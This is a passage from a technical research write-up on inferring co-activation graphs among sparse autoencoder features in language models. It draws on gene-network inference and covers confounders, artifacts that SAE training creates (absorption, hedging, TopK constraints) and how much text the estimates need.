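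These clusters also reappeared in other brain datasets, because the same cell types are present in every brain. Reproducibility is therefore weak evidence that genes in a cluster regulate one another. Similarly, a link that appears in the Gemma Scope graphs for both FineWeb and biology text could come from kinds of writing that both collections contain, such as lists of references.

The counterpart of the cell mix is the mix of text in a corpus. Suppose source $k$ supplies a share $\pi_k$ of the tokens and feature $a$ has firing rate $f_{ak}$ there and $f_a$ overall. The covariance of two features then has two parts:

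$$\operatorname{cov}(s_a,s_b) = \sum_k \pi_k \operatorname{cov}_k(s_a,s_b) + \sum_k \pi_k\,(f_{ak}-f_a)(f_{bk}-f_b)$$

The first part is the average covariance within sources, and the second comes entirely from differences between sources. Suppose 10% of a million tokens are code, and two features each fire on 1% of code tokens, independently of each other, and never elsewhere. They would be expected to fire together on ten tokens, compared with one if they were independent across the whole corpus. Their correlation is only 0.009, but if no other feature indicates that the text is code, their Ising coupling is 2.3. For rare features, the mix of sources in a corpus can produce large couplings while barely affecting correlations.

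Counting by document makes text even more like tissue, because a document pools many tokens as a tissue sample pools many cells. Farahbod and Pavlidis found that pooling could also hide real structure. Two groups of genes that formed distinct clusters within neurons were harder to tell apart in whole tissue, partly because some of their genes were active in the same cell types. Counting by document could likewise merge groups of features that are separate within each subject.

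When Farahbod and Pavlidis subtracted the estimated effect of the cell mix, the two groups separated again, mainly because links between them disappeared. But the corrected network as a whole did not agree significantly better with networks from single cells. This may be partly because they had to estimate the mix. *Cell type heterogeneity in gene co-expression networks* (2025) gives a simulated example with varying cell proportions in which correction removed the false correlations and kept the real ones. Many text collections record where each document came from, so an analyst can fit a separate graph for each source instead of estimating the mix.

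### Removing broad components

Gene-expression data also have batch effects, differences due to how and when a laboratory processed the samples. A batch effect can change the measured expression of thousands of genes at once, and the laboratory may not have recorded its cause. The equivalent in text is whatever a document gets from its source, such as a website's menus, cookie notices or formatting.

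Such broad effects tend to dominate the first principal components of the data. Parsana, Ruberman and colleagues therefore removed these components before building a network (*Addressing confounding artifacts in reconstruction of gene co-expression networks*, 2019). They chose how many to remove by comparing the data with shuffled copies, then regressed every gene on those components and kept the residuals. They argue that this is safe if real networks are sparse and a few genes have most of the links, because regulation then affects too few genes at a time to shape the main components.

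They tested the method on 5,000 genes in eight human tissues, with 304 to 430 samples each, and counted a link as correct if both genes belonged to the same known biological pathway. In most tissues, removing components reduced the share of false links for both WGCNA and the graphical lasso, so partial correlation alone had evidently not protected the graphical lasso from broad hidden causes. Correcting for a single known factor, such as RNA quality, had little effect. However, removing components did not reduce the number of real links that either method missed.

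The risk is that a real module can be a principal component too. Suppose $m$ genes all have pairwise correlation $r$ and are unrelated to the rest. After rescaling every gene to a variance of 1, their shared component has variance $1+(m-1)r$. Removing it changes every correlation in the group from $r$ to exactly

$$-\frac{1}{m-1},$$

whatever $r$ was. For a group of 50, every correlation becomes −0.02. The result is the same whether a batch effect or a transcription factor caused the correlations.

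Batch effects and modules differ in the size of the components they produce. A batch effect that gives all 5,000 genes pairwise correlations of 0.1 has a component with variance 501, while a module of 50 genes with correlations of 0.39 has one with variance 20. Removing only the largest component would delete the batch effect and keep the module, but removing more components could delete the module too.

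Comparison with shuffled data would be a poor way to choose that number for SAE features. With $N$ variables and $n$ samples, a group's component stands out from noise roughly when

$$(m-1)\,r > \sqrt{N/n}.$$

For 5,000 genes and 350 samples, the right side is 3.8, so at a correlation of 0.39 only groups of 11 or more genes would stand out. For the Llama dictionary and a million tokens, it is 0.18, so even a pair of features with that same correlation would stand out. The procedure would then remove even the link between the medical and abbreviation features, whose correlation is 0.28. With this much text, nearly every group worth finding could count as a significant component.

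Cote, Young and Huckins (2022), in *Comparison of confound adjustment methods in the construction of gene co-expression networks*, found evidence of overcorrection in gene data as well. They compared six treatments, including component removal and no correction, on data from seven human tissues. Their main test used reference lists of related and unrelated gene pairs, and component removal scored worse on it than no correction. None of the corrections substantially improved on the uncorrected data.

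The apparent contradiction with Parsana and colleagues comes largely from differences in scoring. When Cote and colleagues calculated the share of false links, component removal reduced it in two of the three tissues both studies used. It also increased the share of real links the network missed. A method that reports few links can easily report few false ones, so a good score on false discoveries alone is not enough. Cote and colleagues note that some earlier studies removed fewer than ten components, apparently without losing real structure, and that the best number is still unknown. Setting the penalty on the low-rank part of a sparse plus low-rank model involves a similar choice.

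Another option is to treat the shared components as the groups. *An integrated method for clustering and association network inference* (Tous and Chiquet, 2025) assigns each variable to one cluster, gives each cluster a hidden variable and estimates a sparse network among the hidden variables. The model can include known factors as predictors, which for text could be the document source. The paper applies the method to protein data and word counts from web pages, among other examples. The approach suits features that fire together but not mutually exclusive ones, because every member of a cluster responds to its hidden variable in the same direction.

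### Tests against known regulation

In 2010, the DREAM5 challenge tested network methods on data with the gene names hidden, so teams couldn't look up the answers. *Wisdom of crowds for robust gene network inference* (Marbach, Costello et al., 2012) compared 29 entries and six standard methods. It scored each on *E. coli*, yeast and a simulated network, using experimentally supported links as the reference for the two organisms. Methods generally did better on *E. coli* and the simulation than on yeast. Of the best two overall, one used random forests, which combine many decision trees, and the other used a nonlinear measure of correlation. Several teams substantially outperformed ARACNE.

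DREAM5 included partial correlation only as part of a combined method, so the results don't show how it ranks alone. The most similar method was sparse regression, usually with the lasso, which predicts each gene from the transcription factors. Regression methods ranked from third best to fourth worst. The best ones, unlike the worst, repeated the fit on many random subsamples. The top regression entry, *TIGRESS*, used 1,000 to 4,000 runs per network. These results support the approach in the LessWrong post, which repeats its regressions 30 times and keeps only recurring links.

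Different methods also made different mistakes. In a cascade, A regulates B and B regulates C, so the link between A and C is indirect. In a feed-forward loop, A also regulates C directly. Regression did better on cascades but often missed links in loops, because A and B carry overlapping information about C and the penalty tends to keep only one. Correlation and mutual information did better on loops and worse on cascades. Regression should have the same problem with near-duplicate features.

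Accuracy also depended on which conditions the data covered. The organisers combined all the teams' predictions for *E. coli*, tested 53 previously unknown links in the laboratory, and confirmed 23. They confirmed 10 of 12 for a regulator of purine metabolism, which changes under many conditions, but none for a regulator of rhamnose metabolism, which becomes active only when that sugar is present. No sample in the data included that condition. A corpus with very few mentions of temperature would similarly reveal little about how temperature features depend on one another.

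BEELINE, a later benchmark, used single-cell data, which avoids averaging over a mixture. *Benchmarking algorithms for gene regulatory network inference from single-cell transcriptomic data* (2020) reports tests of 12 methods on more than 400 simulated datasets and five experimental ones. One of the methods, PPCOR, calculates partial correlations without a sparsity penalty. It was among the top four on both kinds of simulated network, but only slightly better than chance on the experimental data.

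Missing measurements may be part of the reason. Single-cell experiments often record a zero for a gene that is active, and PPCOR's accuracy fell moderately when the researchers added such zeros to simulated data. SAE codes have a similar problem when absorption prevents a feature from firing on a concept that is present. A more worrying result for anyone who wants direct links is that even methods that ranked links by more than plain correlation confused indirect links with direct ones. On simulated networks built from published biological models, a very large share of the methods' false links joined genes connected through one intermediate gene.

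*CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) tests gene-network inference methods against experiments that suppressed individual genes, 622 in one human cell line and 383 in another. If a method predicts that gene A affects gene B, the benchmark measures how much B's expression changed when A was suppressed. It also checks how often B changed when the method predicted no path from A to B. Neither test distinguishes a direct effect from one that passes through other genes.

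The method closest to partial correlation was the PC algorithm, which deletes a link when two genes appear independent given some set of other genes. It ranked eighth of 12 on one cell line and fifth on the other. These rankings are hard to interpret because the algorithm could not handle all the genes at once, so the researchers ran it on separate subsets and combined the results. Any gene outside a subset could then be a hidden cause of the links found within it. Splitting a large dictionary into blocks to save computing would create the same problem.

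Methods given the suppression data did not perform better overall than methods that used only undisturbed cells. Most of the methods that used only undisturbed cells also improved little with more cells, as one would expect if bias rather than noise caused most of their errors. Chevalley and colleagues report major progress in a later open contest, so the first result may reflect immature methods. Intervening on a language model is far easier than intervening on cells, since a researcher can ablate a group of features on as many tokens as needed.

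### Pooling several methods

The most consistent gain in DREAM5 came from combining methods. Marbach and colleagues ranked every possible link by its average rank across all the teams' predictions. Compared with the 35 individual methods, this pooled network came first on the simulated data, third on *E. coli* and sixth on yeast, and had by far the best overall score. No single method did well on every dataset. Combining as few as three methods could help substantially, especially if they worked in different ways, and including a minority of poor entries did little harm.

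Pooling also helped identify hubs. *ComHub* used the DREAM5 predictions to estimate how many genes each transcription factor regulates. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with the true numbers for the simulated network, but only 0.38 with the known numbers for *E. coli*. Six methods were enough to reach 85 to 90% of those correlations.

For SAE features, an analyst could pool results from an Ising model, partial correlation and a mutual-information method such as ARACNE. In the Spanish football example, ARACNE would lower the average rank of the false link that partial correlation reports. But pooling can't correct an error that every method makes. *Assessment of Network Inference Methods* examined predictions for five simulated networks of 100 genes and found 32 to 78 real links in each that every prediction had missed. Between 56% and 86% of these links were impossible to infer from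 the data. All three methods would also report a false link caused by an unrecorded topic, and their agreement would make it seem more reliable.

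## Dependencies created by the sparse autoencoder itself

Some of the dependence in a table of codes comes from the SAE that produced it. The SAE's rule for limiting active features and its training objective both favour some combinations of features over others. These dependencies are real properties of the codes, so using a better estimator or more text would only confirm them.

### When exactly k features fire

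A TopK SAE activates $k$ features on every token, so the on/off values always satisfy

$$\sum_i s_i = k.$$

The consequences below are our own derivations, not results from a paper.

A constant has zero covariance with everything, so for every feature $a$

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \operatorname{cov}(s_a, s_b) = -\operatorname{var}(s_a).$$

Each feature's covariances with the others therefore add up to a negative number, even if the concepts in the text are unrelated. Every row of the covariance matrix also sums to zero, so the matrix has no inverse and the precision matrix does not exist. Correlating residuals doesn't help either, because the features other than $a$ and $b$ determine the sum $s_a + s_b$ exactly. The two residuals are therefore always equal and opposite. Unless both are zero, their correlation is −1 for every pair.

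Shrinkage makes the matrix invertible, but the partial correlations then depend on how much we shrink. Suppose a TopK dictionary has 32,768 features, $k = 64$, equal firing rates and no structure apart from the fixed number of active features. Multiplying every correlation by $1-\lambda$, as Schäfer and Strimmer did for genes, gives every pair a partial correlation of −0.003 if $\lambda = 0.01$ and −0.23 if $\lambda = 0.0001$. Leaving out $m$ features instead of shrinking gives every remaining pair a partial correlation of $-1/(m+1)$. Nodewise regression with a short list of candidates leaves out thousands of features, so it largely avoids the problem.

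Conditional independence fails too. If $k-1$ of the other features are active, exactly one of $a$ and $b$ must be on, so each determines the other. This makes nearly every pair conditionally dependent, and the Markov property doesn't apply because it requires every pattern to be possible. An unpenalised logistic regression for $a$ can predict it from the fixed total with an intercept of $w(k-\tfrac12)$ and a weight of $-w$ on every other feature. The log-odds are then $w/2$ when $a$ is on and $-w/2$ when it is off. The fit keeps improving as $w$ grows, which drives every coupling towards minus infinity.

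An Ising model restricted to the patterns with $k$ active features can have finite couplings, but they are not unique. Pick any number $\alpha_a$ for each feature and add $\alpha_a + \alpha_b$ to every coupling $J_{ab}$. The exponent changes by

$$\sum_{a<b} (\alpha_a + \alpha_b)\, s_a s_b = \sum_a \alpha_a s_a \sum_{b \neq a} s_b = (k-1)\sum_a \alpha_a s_a,$$

because $k-1$ other features are on whenever $a$ is. Lowering each field $h_a$ by $(k-1)\alpha_a$ cancels the change. If all the $\alpha_a$ are equal, every coupling moves up or down by the same amount, so the data can't determine the signs.

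Suppose a dictionary has six features in three pairs of partners, and two features fire on each of 240 tokens. Each pair of partners fires together 40 times, and each of the 12 other pairs 10 times. All three of these solutions fit the data perfectly:

| Rule for choosing a solution | Coupling of partners | Coupling of other pairs | Signed cohesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of absolute couplings (L1) | 1.39 | 0 | 0.2 |
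| Smallest sum of squared couplings (L2) | 1.11 | −0.28 | −0.6 |
| Partners set to zero | 0 | −1.39 | −0.8 |

The data determine only the difference of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ between the two kinds of pair. With Bhalla and colleagues' rule and a threshold of 0.5, the six features would count as diluted under an L1 penalty and shattered under an L2 penalty. The L1 solution is more sensible if most pairs are unrelated, because it tends to set the most common value to zero. Some comparisons, such as $J_{ab} + J_{cd} - J_{ac} - J_{bd}$, don't depend on the penalty because the arbitrary numbers cancel.

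### How much the number of active features has to vary

Some TopK codes have fewer than $k$ active features, because one of the $k$ largest scores may be zero or negative. A few such tokens can make the covariance matrix invertible without making the results useful. The next table gives the effect on a dictionary of 32,768 features with about 64 active per token, again with equal firing rates and no other structure:

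| Number of active features | Coincidences relative to chance | Partial correlation of every pair |
|---|---|---|
| Always 64 | −1.6% | −1 |
| 63 on 1% of tokens, otherwise 64 | −1.6% | −0.16 |
| Standard deviation of 1 | −1.5% | −0.002 |
| Standard deviation of 8, as for independent features | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of 20 | +8% | +0.00003 |

Fixing the number of active features hardly affects raw co-activation but can ruin partial correlations. The effect is much smaller if that number varies by even one or so. Using activation strengths also avoids the exact constraint, because they don't add up to a constant.

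L1, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs avoid this constraint more fully because they let the number of active features vary. Bussmann and colleagues explain that JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature. The algebra above therefore doesn't apply to the Llama dictionary, which uses BatchTopK, or to the Gemma Scope dictionaries, which use JumpReLU.

When the number of active features varies widely between tokens, it acts as a shared cause, as the last row of the table shows. Tokens with a lot to represent activate many features at once, so unrelated features coincide more often than they would by chance. Adding this number to each regression as a control would bring back the TopK problem, because subtracting the count of the other active features from it reveals whether the predicted feature is active.

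### A parent that falls silent

Changing the activation rule doesn't remove the effects of training. The best-studied of these is absorption, in which the feature for a general concept stops firing when a more specific feature fires. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reproduced it using four artificial concepts with perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. The first concept was present 25% of the time and the other three 5% each. When the concepts occurred independently, an L1 SAE with four features recovered all of them perfectly.

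The team then allowed the second concept (the child) to appear only with the first (the parent), as "poodle" appears only with "dog", and kept the child's overall rate at 5%. The parent's feature now fired only when the child was absent. The child's feature added both concepts' directions to the reconstruction, so the parent's direction was not lost.

Their proof shows why training favours this. Let $\delta$ run from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption. When both concepts are present, the parent's feature fires at $1-\delta$ and the child's at 1, and the child's decoder direction supplies the missing share $\delta$ of the parent. Reconstruction is perfect throughout, while the average sparsity penalty is

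$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10},$$

where $p_{11}$ is the probability that both concepts are present and $p_{10}$ that only the parent is. In the toy setting, full absorption lowers the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25. The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer. If its length stays at one, as in many SAEs, the child's feature must fire at $\sqrt2$ and the penalty falls only to about 0.27, which is still an improvement.

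Absorption reverses the sign of the dependence between parent and child features. With one feature per concept, their correlation would be 0.40. After full absorption they never fire together and their correlation is −0.11, even though the underlying activations are the same.

Absorption can also create a false link to a third feature. Suppose a topic feature T fires on 10% of tokens, and A fires on half of those tokens and nowhere else. B also fires on half of the T tokens, independently of A, and on 1% of other tokens. A and B are independent given T, so their coupling is zero. If A absorbs T, then T no longer fires where A does, and A is the only one of the two that marks the topic on those tokens. A and B now have a coupling of 4.6, the same as the coupling between T and B. An Ising model fits the new codes exactly, so a goodness-of-fit test would not detect the false link.

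Absorption is often incomplete. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent concept's strength vary, the parent's feature still fired weakly alongside the child's, at 0.22, when both concepts had strength 1. It didn't fire at all when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. Binarising at zero would count the weak firings as co-activation, but a higher cut-off would count them as exclusion. Absorption was milder when the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, with the parent's feature firing at 0.67 when both were present and at 1 when the parent was alone. Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 concepts, so it doesn't require an L1 penalty.

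In Gemma 2 2B, a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" did not fire on the word "short", but a feature for "short" did. The "short" feature's decoder direction was only about a fifth as similar to the model's "starts with S" direction as the first feature's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed roughly the same amount along that direction. Removing the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but removing it had almost no effect once the "starts with S" component had been taken out of its direction.

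The same test found absorption in every SAE examined, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. The evidence is limited to first letters, so we don't know how common absorption is for concepts such as weekdays. Even for first letters, the test probably undercounts absorption, because it doesn't count cases where the main feature fires weakly or several features share the absorbed direction.

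Strong evidence that "Monday" and "Tuesday" exclude each other depended on a general weekday feature that fires on both. If weekdays behave like first letters, absorption would stop that feature from firing on those tokens, which would weaken the evidence for grouping them.

### Mixed features in narrow dictionaries

A wide dictionary encourages absorption, but an SAE with too few features for all the concepts may instead mix a concept that lacks its own feature into the feature for a correlated one. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging and attributes it to the reconstruction error. An SAE with one feature for two correlated concepts reduces its average error by representing both imperfectly.

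They demonstrated this with a single feature and two perpendicular concepts, the first present 25% of the time. When the concepts were independent, the feature represented the first concept cleanly. The results changed once they were related:

| Chance of second concept with first / without it | What the single feature learned |
|---|---|
| 20% / 0% | First concept plus some of the second |
| 20% / 10% | The same under a weak L1 penalty, but only the first concept under a strong one |
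| 10% / 20% | First concept minus some of the second |

When the SAE had a feature for each concept, it learned both correctly in the last two cases, so correlation alone is harmless if the dictionary is wide enough. In the first case, which is a strict hierarchy, a second feature leads to absorption instead.

Hedging probably creates dependence through the missing concept. Suppose the dictionary has no feature for legal text, and the features for "court" and "judge" each contain a little of it. Legal text would then raise both scores, and one of the features might fire weakly on tokens unrelated to its own word. If a feature instead contained a negative amount of the missing concept, it would be less likely to fire when that concept is present. Chanin and colleagues did not measure co-activation, so the size of these effects is unknown.

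They did measure hedging itself in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They added 64 features to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones. The movement was largest in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer. It shrank with width, but at 65,536 features it was still more than random directions would produce. BatchTopK SAEs avoid the fixed total but hedged more than L1 SAEs.

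### What an optimal dictionary can contain

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, asks which pairs of features could survive ideal training with an L1 penalty. If a small change to the codes would lower the loss, training has not reached an optimum. Ruling out such changes gives a condition that every pair must meet. For features 1 and 2, let $m$ be the average activation of feature 2 and define

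$$u = \frac{z_2 - m}{m},$$

which is −1 whenever feature 2 is off. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the two decoder directions. Then $-\cos\theta$ must lie between the smallest and largest values of $u$ on tokens where feature 1 is off. The same must hold with the features swapped.

A strict parent-child pair fails this test. Whenever the dog feature is off, the poodle feature is off too, so $u$ is always −1. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, so the two features can both be part of an optimal dictionary only if they have the same direction.

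Mutually exclusive features pass easily. When the "Monday" feature is off, the "Tuesday" feature is sometimes on and sometimes off. If "Tuesday" is an on/off feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens, $u$ ranges from −1 to 999, which allows any angle. Splitting and absorption both turn a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories. With absorption, one of those categories is "dog, but no breed with its own feature".

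Exclusive features in families of more than two are usually but not always stable. They are stable for any arrangement of directions if, for each member, the others together are on at most half the time. Seven weekday features that cover 0.7% of tokens easily meet this condition. The exception is a family in which exactly one member is on at every token, which is unstable if the directions are perpendicular or positively aligned. Such a family has a constant total and a singular covariance matrix, like a TopK code with $k = 1$.

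Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an L1 SAE for GPT-2 and found no violations among 14 million pairs. However, the condition depends on which combinations ever occur, not how often they occur. If the poodle feature fires on even one token where the dog feature is off, the pair can pass. The result therefore rules out strict hierarchies but not hierarchies with rare exceptions, which would still show strong co-activation.

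Violations did appear when he ran the SAE on text unlike its training data. On French Wikipedia, a feature for French loanwords fired so widely that it was on whenever a feature for "as" or "like" was. The two had no such relationship in English web text. Collecting co-activations from text similar to the SAE's training data is therefore safer, since unfamiliar text can create parent-child pairs that training would have removed.

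The clearest case of exclusion created by the SAE involves features that fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. Earlier work on Gemma 2 found that these come in pairs with opposite decoder directions. Dorrell shows that if a single quantity is above its minimum more than half the time, the best non-negative code splits it into two features, one for high values and one for low. The two never fire together, even though they represent the same quantity. The pairs disappeared in SAEs that allow negative activations, which strongly suggests that the exclusion comes from requiring activations to be non-negative.

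With a large dictionary, L1 training more strongly favors features that exclude each other. Two perpendicular features that each fire at strength 1 incur an L1 penalty of 2, while a single feature in the direction of their sum incurs about 1.41. If the dictionary has enough features, the optimum therefore has one feature for each direction in which the data lie. This theory covers ideal L1 training, not TopK designs or the limits of a real encoder. However, absorption also occurs in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, which suggests that those designs face similar pressure.

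Negative couplings within a family are therefore weak evidence about the model's geometry. The model may represent the concepts separately, as when a token can't be both "Monday" and "Tuesday", or the SAE may have divided something the model represents together. Positive couplings are harder to attribute to the sparsity penalty, though hedging, absorption and a varying number of active features can all produce them.

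### Known concepts and known correlations

With artificial data, we can compare an SAE's codes with the concepts that produced its input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) provide such data in *SynthSAEBench*, on a larger scale than the toy models. Their benchmark has 16,384 concepts in a 768-dimensional space, and most of the concepts belong to hierarchies with mutually exclusive siblings. They recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 features, because real dictionaries probably have fewer features than the model has concepts.

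Twenty-five hidden signals create weaker correlations across the whole set of concepts. Each concept has a Gaussian score that depends partly on these signals, and the concept is present when its score exceeds a threshold. Macke and colleagues modelled neurons with shared input in much the same way.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the correlation-strength setting from 0 to 0.25 and trained five types of SAE with about 25 active features. Most types reconstructed the activations better as correlations grew, but their features became slightly worse at detecting individual concepts. Hedging would produce this pattern. The match between decoder directions and true directions showed no clear trend. Changing the number of hidden signals from 1 to 100 made almost no difference.

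The paper suggests that the correlations had small effects because hierarchy and overlapping directions may have overshadowed them. Another likely reason is that the correlations were weak. At the standard setting of 0.1, the scores of two concepts typically have a correlation of about 0.05, positive or negative. A safeguard also scales all the signals down if any concept depends on them too heavily. By our calculation, it takes effect at a setting of about 0.12 and caps the typical correlation near 0.08, so the upper half of the tested range should barely strengthen the correlations. The small effects are therefore weak evidence that strongly correlated concepts would cause little trouble.

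The benchmark also did not test whether co-activation among features matches co-activation among concepts, though it would be well suited to that. A researcher could fit the same graph twice, once to the true concepts and once to the SAE's codes, and attribute the differences to the SAE. If parent-child links are positive in the first graph and negative in the second, absorption is the likely cause. The test would need stronger correlations than the standard setting provides, and a second version with continuous concepts, which the benchmark lacks.

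### Checks on real dictionaries

Repeating the analysis with several SAEs would help show which links in a real model come from the SAE itself. Comparing TopK with L1 or JumpReLU would reveal links caused by TopK's fixed number of active features, and an SAE that allows negative activations would reveal pairs of features that represent the positive and negative sides of one quantity. Absorption tends to grow with dictionary width while hedging shrinks, so a link that appears only in the widest or only in the narrowest dictionary may be an artifact.

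Retraining with different random seeds is a weaker check. It exposes arbitrary divisions, but absorption should recur across seeds because it lowers the training loss. Agreement between architectures has a similar limit, because all of them are trained to produce sparse codes.

A more direct check is to train a linear probe for "dog" on the activation vectors of labelled examples, then apply it to tokens where only the poodle feature fires. If the probe still detects "dog", the exclusion between "dog" and "poodle" exists only in the code. Chanin and colleagues used such probes to find the missing first letters. The method needs a labelled concept, so it can test a suspected family but can't search a whole dictionary for unknown ones.

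## How much data the estimates need

Chance also produces dependencies, and ruling it out takes more text than the size of the table suggests. For each of the Llama dictionary's 537 million pairs, the important number is how often the two features would coincide if they were independent:

$$\mu = n\,p_a\,p_b$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the firing rates. At the mean rate of 1/512, $\mu$ is about 3.8 per million tokens. Two features that each fire on 0.01% of tokens would fire together once in 100 million tokens.

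### Exclusion needs more text than attraction

If tokens were independent draws, the number of coincidences would roughly follow a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none would be $e^{-\mu}$. Testing every pair requires a strict threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% by the number of tests, which gives about $9 \times 10^{-11}$. A count of zero is that unlikely only if

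$$\mu \geq \ln\frac{537{,}000{,}000}{0.05} \approx 23.1.$$

At the mean rate, this takes about 6 million tokens. At a rate of 0.01%, it takes 2.3 billion, nearly five times as many as Bhalla and colleagues used to train the SAE.

Attraction is easier to establish, because coincidences can exceed the expected number many times over but can't fall below zero. If a pair coincides ten times as often as chance predicts, it typically passes the same threshold once $\mu$ reaches 1.5, with 15 coincidences:

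| Firing rate of each feature | Coincidences expected per million tokens | Tokens to establish tenfold attraction | Tokens to establish complete exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 15,000 | 230,000 |
| 0.2% (the mean) | 3.8 | 390,000 | 6 million |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.5 million | 23 million |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 150 million | 2.3 billion |

Near-duplicates need even less data. Two features that fire on 0.01% of tokens and always fire together would pass after three joint firings, which takes about 30,000 tokens.

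The number of pairs has little effect on these totals. If a million pairs were exclusive, the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would lower the required $\mu$ only from 23 to about 9. The firing rate matters far more because the text needed grows with the inverse square of the rate. Doubling the dictionary while keeping 64 active features per token halves the mean rate and roughly quadruples the text needed.

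This is a serious problem for shattered concepts, whose features exclude each other. If a concept is present on a share $q$ of tokens and $m$ features divide it equally, each fires at a rate of $q/m$, so establishing exclusion for one pair takes $23.1\,m^2/q^2$ tokens. For seven weekday features that together cover 0.7% of tokens, that is 23 million tokens. If 70 features divided the same 0.7%, it would be 2.3 billion, so the group is harder to find from exclusion when an SAE shatters the concept more finely.

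Two approaches need less data. The first tests a suspected family as a whole. If the weekday features were independent, their 21 pairs would produce about 21 coincidences in a million tokens, so the chance of seeing none would be about one in a billion. The family must be chosen in advance, though, perhaps from decoder directions. The second approach looks within a shared context, such as the weekday tokens, where "Monday" and "Tuesday" have an expected count of 143 per million tokens of text. Even if an analyst tried every feature as a possible context for every pair, the required count would rise only from 23 to about 33, which takes 230,000 tokens. This works only if the dictionary has the context feature and absorption hasn't stopped it from firing.

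The synthetic benchmark that Bhalla and colleagues used did not have this shortage of data. It has 512 features and a million evaluation samples, with eight features active per sample, so an average pair of features would be active together 244 times by chance. The Llama dictionary would need 64 million tokens to reach the same count. The paper does not state how many tokens the Ising fit on Llama used.

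### What the theorems guarantee

Counting coincidences treats each pair separately, whereas the graphical lasso and penalised logistic regression estimate a whole graph. Ravikumar, Wainwright and colleagues (2008), in *High-dimensional covariance estimation by minimizing ℓ1-penalized log-determinant divergence*, proved that, under certain conditions, the graphical lasso finds every link with the right sign if the number of samples is at least of the order of

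$$\left(d^2 + \frac{1}{\Theta_{\min}^2}\right)\log N.$$

For penalised logistic regression on Ising models, the 2010 theorem by Ravikumar and colleagues requires on the order of $d^3 \log N$ samples, where $N$ is the number of variables and $d$ is the largest number of neighbours any variable has. With $n$ samples, it guarantees finding couplings only if they are larger than some multiple of $\sqrt{d \log N / n}$, so halving the weakest coupling of interest quadruples the text required.

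Doubling the number of features increases $\log N$ by only 7%, so large dictionaries look manageable. Hubs increase the data requirement more. A topic feature linked to 50 word features gives $d = 50$ and $d^3 = 125{,}000$, and this one feature then sets the requirement for the entire graph. Logarithmic growth also depends on the variables having light tails. On/off values do, but activation strengths may not. If only their eighth moments are bounded, the number of samples the graphical lasso needs grows slightly faster than $N$.

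Both theorems assume incoherence, which means roughly that a variable's true neighbours must not predict its non-neighbours too well. If this condition fails, more data doesn't help. Ravikumar and colleagues describe a graph of four variables in which five of the six pairs are linked. Once the correlation along the outer links exceeds about 0.23, the graphical lasso gets the graph wrong at any sample size. By our calculation, nodewise regression meets its own condition up to a correlation of 0.5. The single-topic example also violates the graphical lasso's condition, which is why the method linked A and B even with unlimited data.

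Wu, Sanghavi and Dimakis (2018), in *Sparse Logistic Regression Learns All Discrete Pairwise Graphical Models*, removed the incoherence condition by discarding small couplings after the fit. Their bound for the Ising model is of the order of

$$\frac{w^2 e^{12w}}{J_{\min}^4}\,\ln\frac{N}{\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure and $J_{\min}$ is the size of the weakest coupling. The width $w$ is the largest value, for any feature, of its field plus all its couplings, ignoring signs. In −1/+1 coding, a feature with firing rate $p$ and no links at all has a field of $\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so

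$$e^{12w} = \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^6.$$

At the Llama dictionary's mean rate, this factor is about $2 \times 10^{16}$. The 2010 theorem avoids the factor by assuming a model without fields. In such a model every feature is on exactly half the time, so the guarantee doesn't cover rare features.

These constants probably come more from the proof methods than from the difficulty of the problem. For two independent features, the information each token provides about their coupling is proportional to $p_a(1-p_a)\,p_b(1-p_b)$. At the mean rate this is about 16,000 times less than for two fair coins, so many more tokens are needed, but the number grows as $1/p^2$, not $1/p^6$. The graphical lasso's explicit constant is also very conservative. Even in a favourable Gaussian case with 32,768 variables, it implies a requirement of more than 800 million samples, whereas a few hundred gave reasonable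 accuracy in Meinshausen and Bühlmann's simulations. The theorems help explain what makes a graph hard to estimate, but they are not useful for choosing the number of tokens.

### How a penalty treats rare features

Without rescaling, a penalty removes links between rare features first. Suppose some features fire on half of all tokens. In a million tokens, the sampling noise in the covariance of two such features has a standard deviation of 0.00025. To keep out chance links among 537 million pairs, the penalty must be about 6.4 times that, or 0.0016. But two features that fire on 0.1% of tokens can't have a covariance above 0.001, so the penalty would remove their link even if they always fired together.

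Rescaling every feature to a variance of 1 solves this problem, but it allows chance coincidences to link rare features. The noise is 0.001 for every pair, and the penalty is about 0.0064. Two features that fire on 0.01% of tokens each fire about 100 times in the sample, so a single coincidence gives them a correlation of 0.01, which is enough for a link. If 10,000 features fired at this rate, about 500,000 of their 50 million pairs would coincide at least once by chance. The AND rule wouldn't help much, because both regressions use the same coincidence. Rescaling also makes real links between mutually exclusive features hard to detect. Two such features at the mean rate have a correlation of only −0.002, so the penalty would remove their link unless the sample had about 11 million tokens.

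The information criterion in IsingFit handles accidental coincidences better. At these rates, it would require three coincidences to justify a link. For exclusion, the log-likelihood gain is roughly $\mu$, so it would require about 3.3 million tokens at the mean rate and 1.6 billion at 0.01%. An analyst could also require a minimum number of coincidences for positive links and a minimum $\mu$ for negative ones, and mark all other pairs as undecided rather than unlinked.

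### Tokens from the same document

So far we have assumed that tokens are independent draws, as in both of Ravikumar's theorems. Broderick and colleagues also need this assumption to show that maximum entropy and maximum likelihood give the same answer. But real features fire in bursts, because a document about football mentions football repeatedly.

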